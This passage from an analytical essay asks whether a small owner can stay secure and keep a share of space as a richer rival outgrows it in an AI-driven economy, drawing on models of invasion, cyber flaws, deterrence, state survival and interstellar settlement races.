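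The paper's model of an invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might break through. Only a limited number of troops can fight at one point before they get in each other's way. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker packs as many troops as it can into a few points. Defenders have the advantage in each local battle, and in the paper's main example an attacker needs two units to overcome one defending unit.

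Suppose there are ten points, at most one unit of force fits at each, and each unit of defence destroys two units of attackers. The defender spreads its force evenly. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. If each side has three units, the attacker gets 1.2 through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to destroy the most that an attacker can bring there, so no attackers get through. A larger attacking force would do no better, because it still couldn't bring more than one unit to any point.

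Extra spending by both sides therefore favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose each owner, including A, keeps forces worth a tenth of its wealth, and a unit of force costs 50.

| Years elapsed | A's defenders | B's attackers | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 147 | 0.9 |
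| 50 | 11.7 | 910 | 0 |

A is in most danger around year 26, when B can fill the front and A's line is still thin. By year 42 A has more than five units and can stop an attacker of any size, although its share of wealth is only about 2.5% and still falling. The amount A needs depends on the length of its front, so a compact holding needs less defence than scattered ones such as distant star systems.

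The model has only one round of fighting, which matters a great deal to A because B's other 900 units stay behind the front. If B could send them in waves, and each of A's units destroyed two of B's before falling, B would destroy A's whole force after losing about 23 units. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change their general pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth. Their pattern also compares sides whose spending rises in proportion, while B's lead over A keeps growing. A's safety therefore depends on replacing losses as fast as B can inflict them.

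B might also invent weapons, such as long-range missiles, that let it concentrate more force on one point. A would then need more defenders at every point.

### Software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people who maintain the software do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *x* of them and the defenders find and fix *y*, each searching at random. The attacker can then expect to have

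*x* × (*N* − *y*) / *N*

flaws left to use. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the result is 0.9. If each side finds five, it is 2.5. If each finds nine, it is back to 0.9, and if the defenders find all ten, it is zero however hard the attacker searches.

A again needs a fixed amount of defence, since the amount depends on the number of flaws and not on B's budget. But the last few flaws matter when the attacker is rich. If B finds all ten and A's side has fixed only nine, B still has a way in. New versions of a program usually bring new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers add them.

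A does not have to pay for all of this work. The defenders in the model are everyone with an interest in fixing the software, which can include B. If A and B run the same operating system, a flaw that B reports to protect itself gets fixed for A too. A small owner is therefore safer with widely used software than with its own system, unless B keeps the flaws it finds secret.

Several layers of protection can compensate for remaining flaws. Suppose each layer independently stops nine attacks in ten. Adding two layers then cuts successful attacks a hundredfold, which more than offsets a 77.5-fold increase in attempts. This calculation fails if a single flaw opens every layer. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models an attacker who has to get past every layer before the defender notices. In this model, small changes in how quickly the defender detects intrusions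 relative to how quickly the attacker gets through can offset very large changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow an attacker down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions.

### When conquest costs more than it gains

A may not need to be able to defeat B if it can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose A spends *d* units of its total wealth *W* on defence, and B must spend three units to overcome each unit of defence. B then spends 3*d* to capture *W* − *d*, so conquest stops being profitable once *d* reaches a quarter of *W*, however rich B is. In year 50, A would have to spend 1,468 units, and B would have to spend about 4,400 to capture about 4,400. If B must spend ten units to overcome each unit of defence, A needs to spend only an eleventh of its wealth, or 534 units.

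An attacker also damages what it is trying to seize. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invader whose effort destroys part of the territory's value. The harder the invader fights, the less it wins, which strengthens the defender's position. If conquering A would destroy half of A's remaining wealth, A could deter a profit-seeking attacker at the 3:1 ratio by spending a seventh of its wealth instead of a quarter.

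This protection weakens if the square law applies, because overwhelming forces suffer few losses. If A's and B's fighters were equally effective in year 50, B could destroy A's whole force while losing less than 1% as many fighters as A, then use the survivors elsewhere. Under the linear law, B would lose as many fighters as A. So A's ability to inflict heavy losses on B depends on preventing B from bringing its whole force into action at once.

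The cost of deterrence also depends on how strongly the balance favours attack or defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states do best when defence has a large advantage, since they can keep the peace with few arms. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because peace then requires heavy spending and wars are still large when they happen. A large advantage for attackers makes wars more likely but tends to make them shorter and smaller, though that would be little help to an owner on the losing side.

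None of this deters an owner that wants A gone regardless of cost. B could spend 4,400 units, less than 1% of its wealth, to remove a neighbour it disliked or to warn others.

### Retaliation that survives an attack

Nuclear weapons come closest to giving a small state a fixed amount of safety. Russia and the United States each have roughly 5,000 warheads, including retired ones. Britain and France have a few hundred each, and North Korea has several dozen. Even the smaller arsenals could each destroy many cities, so a country can deter an attack on its survival without having as many warheads as its rival. Jervis describes mutual deterrence as a situation in which neither side can protect itself.

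To deter B, A only has to threaten a loss that outweighs what B hopes to gain by attacking. In year 50 B could gain at most A's 5,870 units, which is 1.3% of B's own wealth. If B were certain that A would retaliate, a threatened loss of slightly more than 1.3% of B's wealth would be enough. If B thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of retaliation, A would have to threaten about 13%. A's small size therefore makes deterrence easier, but as with any threat of mutual ruin, it is hard to convince B that A would carry it out.

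A's weapons also have to survive a surprise attack. Suppose A has four submarines, and B has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. At least one survives 94% of the time. If B's chance of finding and destroying each one rises to 90%, at least one survives only 34% of the time. A could raise that to 98.5% by building up to 40 submarines. But extra submarines give little protection if B develops a sensor that reveals all of them at once.

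The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could make this worse if it can detect faint traces of a submarine or mobile launcher in large amounts of sensor data. AI could also help A design decoys and hide its forces. But as B gets richer, it can collect more data and check more possible hiding places, so A may have to spend more to stay hidden.

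Missile defence could make the surviving weapons less effective. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if the attacker launches *x* missiles, the defender fires *n* interceptors at each, and each interceptor hits with probability *p*, then *x*(1 − *p*)^*n* missiles get through. If the numbers of missiles and interceptors both double, *n* stays the same and twice as many missiles get through. Extra spending by both sides therefore favours the side firing missiles, here A.

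But *n* would change over time, because B's wealth grows faster than A's. Suppose *p* is 50%, interceptors cost as much as missiles, and both owners spend the same fraction of their wealth. In year 0, A has 100 missiles and B has 100 interceptors, so 50 missiles get through. In year 25, A has about 1,080 missiles, but B has about nine interceptors for each, so only about two get through. By year 50, almost none would. If an interceptor cost ten times as much as a missile, this decline would take about 26 years longer. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could keep adding interceptors without limit, because they would interfere with one another. A decoy that fooled one interceptor might also fool all the rest.

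Even a secure nuclear force does not prevent every kind of attack. Engelsberg Ideas' *Revisionism reconsidered* notes that some people have begun to doubt the protection nuclear weapons give after Iran struck Israel, Ukraine struck Russia, and India struck deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. All three targets had nuclear weapons, but the attacks were limited and none of the targets lost its independence. A deterrent may keep A in existence while B takes small things that A would not risk a nuclear war to keep.

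### How small states survive

Small states show what can happen to small owners that have no reliable government above them. Finland, which refused Stalin's demands in 1939, suggests that a small state's own forces can matter. It lost the war and a good deal of territory, but its resistance had made conquest difficult, and it kept its independence. Kuwait was much richer per person than Iraq, but Iraq overran it within two days in 1990. Kuwait recovered its independence because a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out. Its wealth had made it a tempting target without giving it an adequate defence, though its oil also gave others a reason to help.

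Location can matter more than wealth. In *State Death in the International System*, Tanisha Fazal (2004) argues that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to lose their independence. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and become stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, which is another form of the commitment problem. Having several large owners instead of one therefore carries a risk for A as well as an advantage. Rivals may bid for A's consent or protect A from one another, but they may also seize A's holdings to keep each other from taking them.

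Far fewer states have lost their independence by force since 1945 than before. In *State Death*, Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States backed. If she is right, many small states have survived because a much larger power chose to enforce that norm, and their own defence spending does little to explain their survival.

Other researchers question how much effect the norm had. *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* finds that states still seize territory, but now tend to take small areas, often with few people and no garrison, and try to avoid a war. It concludes that most of the evidence for the norm does not hold up against new data, and that conquest changed because war declined. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) covers only the developing world and does not find the improvement in sovereign states' survival that earlier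 research reported.

Aggressors tend to seize small, unguarded places, which puts A's at risk. B could take an empty island or an unused orbital slot and leave A to decide whether to start a war over it. A therefore needs some presence on everything it wants to keep, just as a wall needs to cover the whole border.

Kenneth Schultz's *Holding the World Together?* (2025) divides explanations for the decline of conquest into economic and technological ones and political ones. The economic and technological explanations are that prosperity depends less on land than it used to, trade gives access to foreign resources without conquest, and war has become more destructive. The political explanations include American leadership, international law and the spread of democracy. Schultz notes that all the political supports are under strain, with Russia holding Ukrainian territory and President Trump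 having talked about annexing Canada and Greenland. Still, he estimates that about 80% of neighbouring pairs of states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. New disputes are very rare after two decades of peace.

Automation could weaken the economic explanation. A conqueror can't easily force skilled people to be inventive, and many of them may leave. But a conqueror could use captured land, power plants and robots without anyone's cooperation, if it could get past the AI systems that still served the old owner. If those systems refuse to work for a thief or destroy themselves, A's wealth is much less worth stealing.

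### When another owner's gain becomes a threat

A deal that makes B much richer and A slightly richer may be dangerous for A if B can profitably use force. Otherwise, A has no reason to mind it. Scholars of international relations argued in the 1980s and 1990s about how much such unequal gains matter to states. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about their own gains, and expected a good deal of cooperation. Structural realists, including Joseph Grieco, thought states worried about whether others gained more, and expected less cooperation.

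In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argued that the two sides did not need to disagree about what states want. A state that cares only about its own wealth will still worry about a rival's gains if the rival can use them to attack successfully. The worry disappears when the rival would lose too much in the fighting for an attack to be worthwhile.

In year 25 of the standard example, A has 542 units and B has 4,770. Suppose a deal would give A another 10 units and B another 1,000. Suppose also that the winner of a war takes everything that survives it, and that each side's chance of winning follows the ratio contest function with a decisiveness of 2.

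| | A's prospects without the deal | A's prospects with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting destroys 20% of all wealth | 542 | 552 |
| Fighting destroys 5% of all wealth | About 64 | About 54 |

In the first row, B would lose by attacking, so A keeps what it has and should take the deal. In the second row, B gains by attacking with or without the deal, so A's expected wealth is its chance of winning multiplied by the wealth that survives. The deal lowers that chance by enough to outweigh the extra wealth, so A should refuse it, even though A cares only about its own wealth in both rows.

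Duncan Snidal argued that concern about relative gains matters less when there are many states, because a state that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal had avoided the problem through his assumptions. For A, the number of large owners matters less than whether they would act together, because ten owners who would all join an attack are no safer for A than one.

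### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

The 2026 evidence does not clearly show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI built for defence can also speed up attacks, sometimes in unpredictable ways, and that how to steer the balance towards safety remains an open question. Epoch AI's polls with Ipsos found no detectable rise in cyber incidents, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary crime, but they cover only a few months.

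In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated searches for software flaws to help attackers at first and defenders in the long run. They added that the tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner because they could fix the flaws that attackers would find. AI has since become far better at finding flaws. Whether it now helps defenders more than attackers depends on how many flaws remain and how quickly people install the fixes.

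Many organisations are slow to install updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that theories predicting a defender's advantage assume that defenders invest in defence. If they don't, even a modest attacker can succeed. A's faithful AI could install every update within minutes and watch A's systems constantly. Good management of this kind can make up for a small share of wealth, so A might be much safer than a careless company with a larger budget.

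Timing favours A less, because B may search for flaws with better models than A can get. The danger is smaller if the makers of common software get those models first and fix the flaws they find.

Biology may be worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI system that predicts protein structures very well but still can't find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker system. A large fortune may not buy safety in such a field, so both A and B could be vulnerable to much smaller opponents.

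### What has to hold for A to be safe

A must be able to keep paying for enough defence. Suppose that in year 50 A needs to spend 500 units a year on defence, about 8.5% of its wealth. If that cost rises by less than 10% a year, the rate at which A's wealth grows, defence becomes a smaller burden over time and A can ignore B's growing fortune. If it rises by 20% a year, in step with B's wealth, it will take up three quarters of A's wealth after 25 years and all of it after about 28. If B can keep raising the cost of defence, an amount that is enough today will protect A only for a time.

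How much defence A needs depends on B's motives. If B wants profit, it will leave A alone as long as an attack would cost more than it brings in. If B wants A's land whatever its losses, or wants A gone, A needs either defences that withstand repeated attacks or a means of retaliation that B can't find and destroy.

A must also survive until it can afford these things. In the invasion example, A could not hold its front alone until year 42. It was most exposed in the middle of the period, when it was already eleven or twelve times richer than at the start. During those decades, A would need a state that enforced its property rights, or allies with a reason to defend it.

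## Does spending now forfeit a permanent share of space?

Even if A keeps its home safe, it could miss out on resources that nobody owns yet, and almost all of those are beyond the Earth. People can only ever reach a limited part of space, and whoever settles that part first may keep everyone else out for good. In that case, space is the largest fixed-supply good, and A could forfeit a permanent share of it by spending now.

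### Why growth runs into a fixed supply

Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the Sun's output at about 30 trillion times as much, and the Milky Way's at 100 billion times the Sun's. If energy use grew by 20% a year, roughly in step with total wealth in the standard example, it would equal the Sun's output after about 170 years and the Milky Way's after about 310. But light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way, so nobody could collect the galaxy's energy that quickly.

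From then on, growth would depend on reaching new stars. If an owner spread out in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it controlled would grow with the cube of the time since it set out, or about 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a millennium. B could no longer outgrow A by reinvesting, because it would have so little to reinvest in. The shares A and B had when they divided the stars might then last indefinitely.

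The expansion of the universe limits how much of space anyone can ever reach. The distances between groups of galaxies are growing at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it.

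These figures assume the standard cosmological model. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that the limits might not apply if the expansion stopped accelerating.

### Delay costs almost nothing

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that we lose about a hundred trillion potential human lives for every second we delay settling our local supercluster, because its stars are burning fuel that nobody uses. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

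Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the number of galaxies that become unreachable. Each year the affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume, or roughly three galaxies. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster or more likely to arrive.

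If A were alone, it would lose about 150 of 20 billion galaxies by spending half its returns for fifty years before setting out. Its main risk is that B reaches the galaxies first.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and anything else it needs from local materials. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, since a one-gram acorn can already grow into an oak. Electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, so the probes would carry fuel only for slowing down on arrival.

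| Fuel for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time needed to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The last column assumes that solar collectors surround the Sun and turn a third of its light into useful power. It allows for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where collisions with dust are more dangerous. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. On arrival, each replicator would build its own collectors and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy, so two or three generations of probes could reach them all.

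If launching takes this little energy, A's small share hardly matters. Suppose A controls 1.3% of the Sun's output in year 50, in line with its share of wealth. It could launch the whole fusion fleet with about 20 days' worth of its energy, while B, with 77.5 times as much, would need slightly more than six hours' worth. Both delays are trivial on a journey of millions of years, so an owner that can collect enough energy to launch can start almost as early as a much richer one.

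At humanity's present rate of energy use, however, launching the fusion fleet would take about 7 billion years, so the launch is a minor use of energy only for owners who already have a sizeable part of the Sun's output. The energy needed also depends on the 30-gram replicator. With a replicator of 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the fusion fleet would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output, or nearly 900,000 years of A's part of it. They regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, even leaving our Local Group of galaxies would become difficult.

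### Can B overtake A?

A's ability to launch may not matter if B can use its extra energy to travel faster. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's actions. The group with more resources wins everything, because it can send the same probes to the same places at a higher speed. The weaker group could send fewer, faster probes to a few valuable targets, but the stronger group could do the same.

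Suppose A has enough energy to launch a probe at half the speed of light. With 77.5 times as much energy, B could launch an equally heavy probe at 99.7% of light speed, ignoring the extra fuel it would need to slow down. A's probe would take about 5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. B's probe could leave almost 2.5 million years later and still arrive first.

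Extra energy eventually stops getting probes to their destinations sooner, because nothing can exceed the speed of light and faster probes are more likely to be destroyed by dust and radiation. If A and B both reach the same practical speed limit, whoever launches first arrives first everywhere. A could beat B by launching in year 0 if B spent 50 years building up its fortune before launching. But launching costs little enough that B could also launch in year 0 and still build up its fortune.

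A head start matters most for nearby space. If A launches a probe at 80% of light speed 50 years before B launches, nothing B sends can overtake it within 200 light years, even at the speed of light. If A's probe travels at 99% of light speed, B cannot overtake it for nearly 5,000 light years. But over a distance of a billion light years, B could make up the 50-year delay by travelling about 50 billionths of the speed of light faster than A.

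Sandberg also describes how a poorer group can win. One group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends a ship straight to a target 200 light years away, arriving after 240 years. A direct trip would take the other group 361 years, but it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy to launch a faster ship, which arrives after 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by settling the nearby stars itself. A is therefore more likely to win by planning well or launching in secret than by matching B's resources, but B's AI is unlikely to make a mistake as elementary as leaving the nearby stars unsettled.

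### Would the winners have to give up everything else?

A also has to worry about how a long race would change the racers. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unsettled star system, so the first to land gets it. A colony that spends time or resources on anything except sending out new ships falls behind. After many generations, all the colonists at the frontier descend from those who travelled at the fastest pace they could sustain.

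In Hanson's model, a colony at the front of this wave founds only one surviving colony on average, however many ships it launches. The frontier colonists gain territory but never enjoy it. Speed has the same effect as saving in the standard example, and an owner that consumes disappears from the frontier.

In Hanson's model, few people stay behind as colonists move the frontier outward, and large amounts of resources that are no use for rapid growth may lie idle behind them. A could live on those resources, though it would have no say at the frontier.

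Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection needs many generations to work. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, at most two or three generations separate the founders from their last colony, which is too few for colonists to evolve into pure racers. Sandberg adds that speed does not take very many resources compared with what it gains. A single solar system has enough to reach 87% of light speed. Even an extreme speed, far beyond what dust would probably allow, would require gathering resources from a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for 87%. The exception is a race in which everyone already travels at the top speed, because each side can then improve its odds only by launching more probes.

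An owner that wants to consume could also delay it, instructing its probes to race first and build the society it wants once nothing is left to claim. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a gram of diamond could store more than all the data in the world, so carrying these instructions would hardly slow a probe down. This works only if the probes still follow their instructions after billions of years, which is easier to believe if we assume faithful AI.

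Ten years after his first model, Hanson wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate strongly before they leave for space, they may not have to race to claim it.

Hanson's later work with three colleagues, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), adds alien competitors. It assumes that some civilisations expand quickly and keep what they take, and estimates that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. We might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If that is right, A and B have far fewer than 20 billion galaxies to divide, but they still lose almost nothing by waiting fifty years, as long as they don't race each other.

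### The nearer race for the Sun

Whoever controls the Sun's energy can decide who gets to launch, so control of the solar system may determine who gets the galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg would capture that energy with solar collectors built from the planet Mercury. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface, which powers machines that mine the planet and launch more collectors into orbit. Each batch takes five years to put in place and then supplies power for mining the next. On their assumptions, the machines use up the whole planet in 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four.

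This requires power to grow more than threefold a year on average. A rival that started the same process four years late would have less than a hundredth of the leader's power when the leader finished, and no planet left to mine. The first square kilometre would be expensive, but a large government could afford it, and A may be able to afford it as easily as B. So whoever starts first could get the right to use most of the Sun's output, and a large fortune would not help an owner that started late.

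*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a country might do this on purpose. The country already has mines and factories in space while its rivals are struggling to survive, and it slowly and secretly makes an investment so large that nobody else would consider it. One contributor to the discussion doubts that controlling the Sun's energy would guarantee victory, because a much more intelligent AI on Earth might still win.

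A country might also win without a secret project. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leading country in AI might gain overwhelming power through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. One of his arguments is that growth may keep accelerating once AI can do all human work. If larger economies then grow faster than smaller ones, a small lead keeps widening.

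Suppose an economy takes ten years to double, and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. A country that starts one doubling ahead of another is twice as large at first, eight times as large after about 30 years, and more than 200 times as large after 38 years. Physical limits must slow its growth before year 40, when the formula would give it infinite output, but by year 38 it has over 99% of the two countries' combined output. Davidson considers how trade, the spread of technology and resources in space could let one nation reach over 99% of world output.

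In the standard example, A falls behind because it consumes. If growth accelerates in this way, an owner that starts slightly behind loses almost all its share even if it saves as much as its rival. A's early spending would then reduce its share far more than the standard example suggests.

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would stop the leader by force. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in developing superintelligent AI, but only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that outgrew the rest could threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it. That would give its rivals good reason to act early. Trammell and Patel also expect capital moved into space to be outside any country's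 jurisdiction, which would make it harder to tax B for A's benefit.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the main spacefaring countries have joined, forbids any country to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or by occupation. Countries must also authorise and supervise what their companies do there. If everyone obeyed the treaty forever, neither A's government nor B's could own a galaxy.

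The treaty does not clearly settle who owns material that somebody digs up. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and elsewhere in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters of these laws compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. The United States and seven other countries endorsed the same view in 2020 when they signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement. More than fifty countries have now signed, but China and Russia have not.

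The comparison with fishing fails when a company can take everything. A company that turned all of Mercury into solar collectors would own every piece of the planet without ever having claimed it. The treaty also has no rule for sharing sunlight, so the company could intercept most of it and leave little for others.

A similar problem could arise much sooner on the Moon. Water ice collects in permanently dark craters near the poles, close to a few ridges that get sunlight most of the time. The Artemis Accords provide for safety zones where other countries should avoid interfering with an operation. These zones are meant to be temporary, but one around a mine that never closes could last indefinitely. Whoever arrives first could therefore hold the best sites without breaking the Outer Space Treaty.

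The Moon Agreement of 1979 would go further by treating the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and setting up an international system to govern their use. No country that can launch people into space has ratified it. No police force enforces the Outer Space Treaty, and any member can leave with a year's notice, so the treaty protects A only while the strongest countries think it is worth obeying.

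### Four ways to divide the galaxies

The law may therefore change before anyone reaches another star. To compare the rules that might replace it, suppose A and B are each half of humanity, about 4 billion people, and they will divide 20 billion galaxies.

| Rule | A's part if they divide space in year 0 | A's part if they divide it in year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First to arrive, with the same top speed for everyone | About half | About half, if A launches as early as B |
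| First to arrive, with more speed for more energy | About half | Almost nothing that B also wants |
| Purchase in proportion to wealth | 10 billion galaxies | 255 million galaxies |
| Equal division per person | 10 billion galaxies | 10 billion galaxies |
| The strongest state decides | Whatever that state grants | Whatever that state grants |

If the first to arrive at a region of space keeps it, an owner's share depends on how fast it can travel compared with others. A poor owner can do very well if dust limits everyone to the same top speed, but very badly if richer owners can travel faster.

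If owners buy galaxies and each spends the same fraction of its wealth on them, A ends up with over 9.7 billion fewer galaxies because of its fifty years of consumption. A could avoid this loss by buying early. Investors would hold a claim that paid nothing yet only if its price rose as fast as other investments, about 20% a year, which is also how fast B's fortune grows. If A bought half of all the claims in year 0 and never sold them, it could spend freely from the rest of its wealth and still own half of space, just as an owner can keep its share of land while its share of other wealth falls.

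Equal division gives each person a little over two galaxies, regardless of wealth. A can lose its share only if it sells it or someone takes it by force.

If the strongest state decides how space is divided, wealth matters only through its effect on that state. A democracy with 350 million citizens could give each of them 57 galaxies and give foreigners none. A would do well if its people were citizens of that state and their votes still counted. If B controlled the state, A would depend on B's generosity.

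The worst of these results looks poor mainly when compared with the best. With 255 million galaxies, each of A's 4 billion people would have about three billion stars, even on Ord's lowest estimate of the number of stars. This does not settle whether anyone would have reason to want more.

### Dividing space before anyone can take it

Several recent proposals would settle in advance who owns space. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of how the arrival of advanced AI could go well, has a supplement on governing space. In its epilogue, people hold permanent property rights over cosmic resources, and some have bought other people's galaxies. Even the poorest are rich by the standards of 2026. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* welcomes this future as better than at least 95% of the outcomes its author expects, but objects that it turns the distribution of wealth before advanced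 AI into a permanent class system.

This is close to A's position, since A would be comfortable while others decided what happened to almost all of space. Under the scenario's rule, the date of the division also matters. If property rights follow wealth, A wants to fix them in year 0 and B wants to wait.

*Carving up the future* compares a hasty division of the universe with the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. They finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, without maps or agreement that he had found a new continent. People might divide the universe just as quickly and with as little idea of what they were giving away. The comparison gives A another reason for caution, because France and England had no part in the treaty and later founded colonies in North America anyway. An early division would protect A only if everyone strong enough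 to ignore it had agreed to it, or if something enforced it.

Enforcement would be hardest far from home. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) points out that cosmic expansion limits the combined distance of a trip out and a message back. Anything that travels more than halfway to the edge of the affectable universe can never get a message home. Half the radius contains an eighth of the volume, so settlers in seven eighths of the galaxies A could settle would never be able to report back to A. Sandberg concludes that settlers need good ground rules before they lose contact, because nobody can impose them later.

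Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI to watch the settlers and stop them from breaking the agreed rules. These monitors would also help people trade across great distances. If an owner on Earth agreed to run a program for an owner in Andromeda in return for a similar favour, neither could easily check the other's computers from so far away, but a trusted monitor at each end could.

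Armstrong and Sandberg describe a less friendly version, in which a dominant group sends "police probes" everywhere to stop anyone else from settling, even if it has no use for the galaxies itself. This would take no more resources than an ordinary settlement programme. The probes could protect A or shut it out, depending on whose rules they enforced, so A would need to have its claims written into those rules before the probes left.

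### Could A hold a distant star?

If A reached a star first, B might still try to take it. Unlike an attacker on Earth, B would have to carry its weapons between stars and then bring them to a stop. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a probe that arrives at 80% of light speed and slows down with a fusion rocket needs a launch mass of 13,600 kilograms for every 30 grams it delivers. At that ratio, B would have to launch about 450,000 tonnes to deliver one tonne of weapons. A could build its weapons from local materials, so its advantage would be far larger than B's 77.5-fold lead in wealth.

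With an antimatter rocket, B would need to launch only about seven tonnes for every tonne delivered, and its wealth could outweigh A's advantage. B could also land a small replicator on an unguarded planet nearby and build an army there, so A would need to occupy the whole neighbourhood.

Attackers who only want to destroy a settlement don't have to slow down when they reach it. One kilogram at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as about 130 million tonnes of TNT. That speed also makes the weapons fragile, because a grain of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit them with the energy of a grenade. A could try to scatter dust in their path. A screen two million kilometres wide, with one grain per square centimetre, would take about 46 million tonnes of material, no more than a small asteroid contains. But B might send a shield ahead of its weapons, and A would have to guess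 which direction they would come from.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, because the defenders could destroy its resources before the invader took control. The invader would then have spent a great deal to gain nothing. Like other deterrents, this fails if the invader wants the defenders gone no matter what it loses, or doesn't believe they would destroy the resources.

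The philosopher Émile P. Torres is more pessimistic, and argued in Nautilus that settling the universe might make humanity's annihilation more likely, drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. Nobody has evidence from actual space settlements, and the outcome depends heavily on details such as how well rockets can slow down.

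A might be able to protect itself by leaving. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small group could send fast probes towards the edge of the affectable universe, and that a stronger group would find out which way the probes had gone too late to catch them. Leaving this way would put A out of B's reach, but A would give up its home and any contact with it.

Even an owner that stayed closer to home would not have to defend itself forever. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried the nearest groups of galaxies too far apart for even light to cross between them. If A still held a whole group by then, no outsider could ever take it.

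## Did past elites keep control as their share fell?

We have not yet seen an owner's share of an automated economy fall. The closest historical match is probably the landowners of nineteenth-century Britain, who grew richer for about fifty years while industry grew faster. If they lost political power merely because others had overtaken them in wealth, A should worry about its falling share even while it can buy everything it needs.

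### Can a loss in one field spread to others?

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author on the original paper says losses of economic, cultural and political influence can reinforce one another. Davidson replies that the same links might work in people's favour, because people start with all three kinds of influence and each could help them keep the other two.

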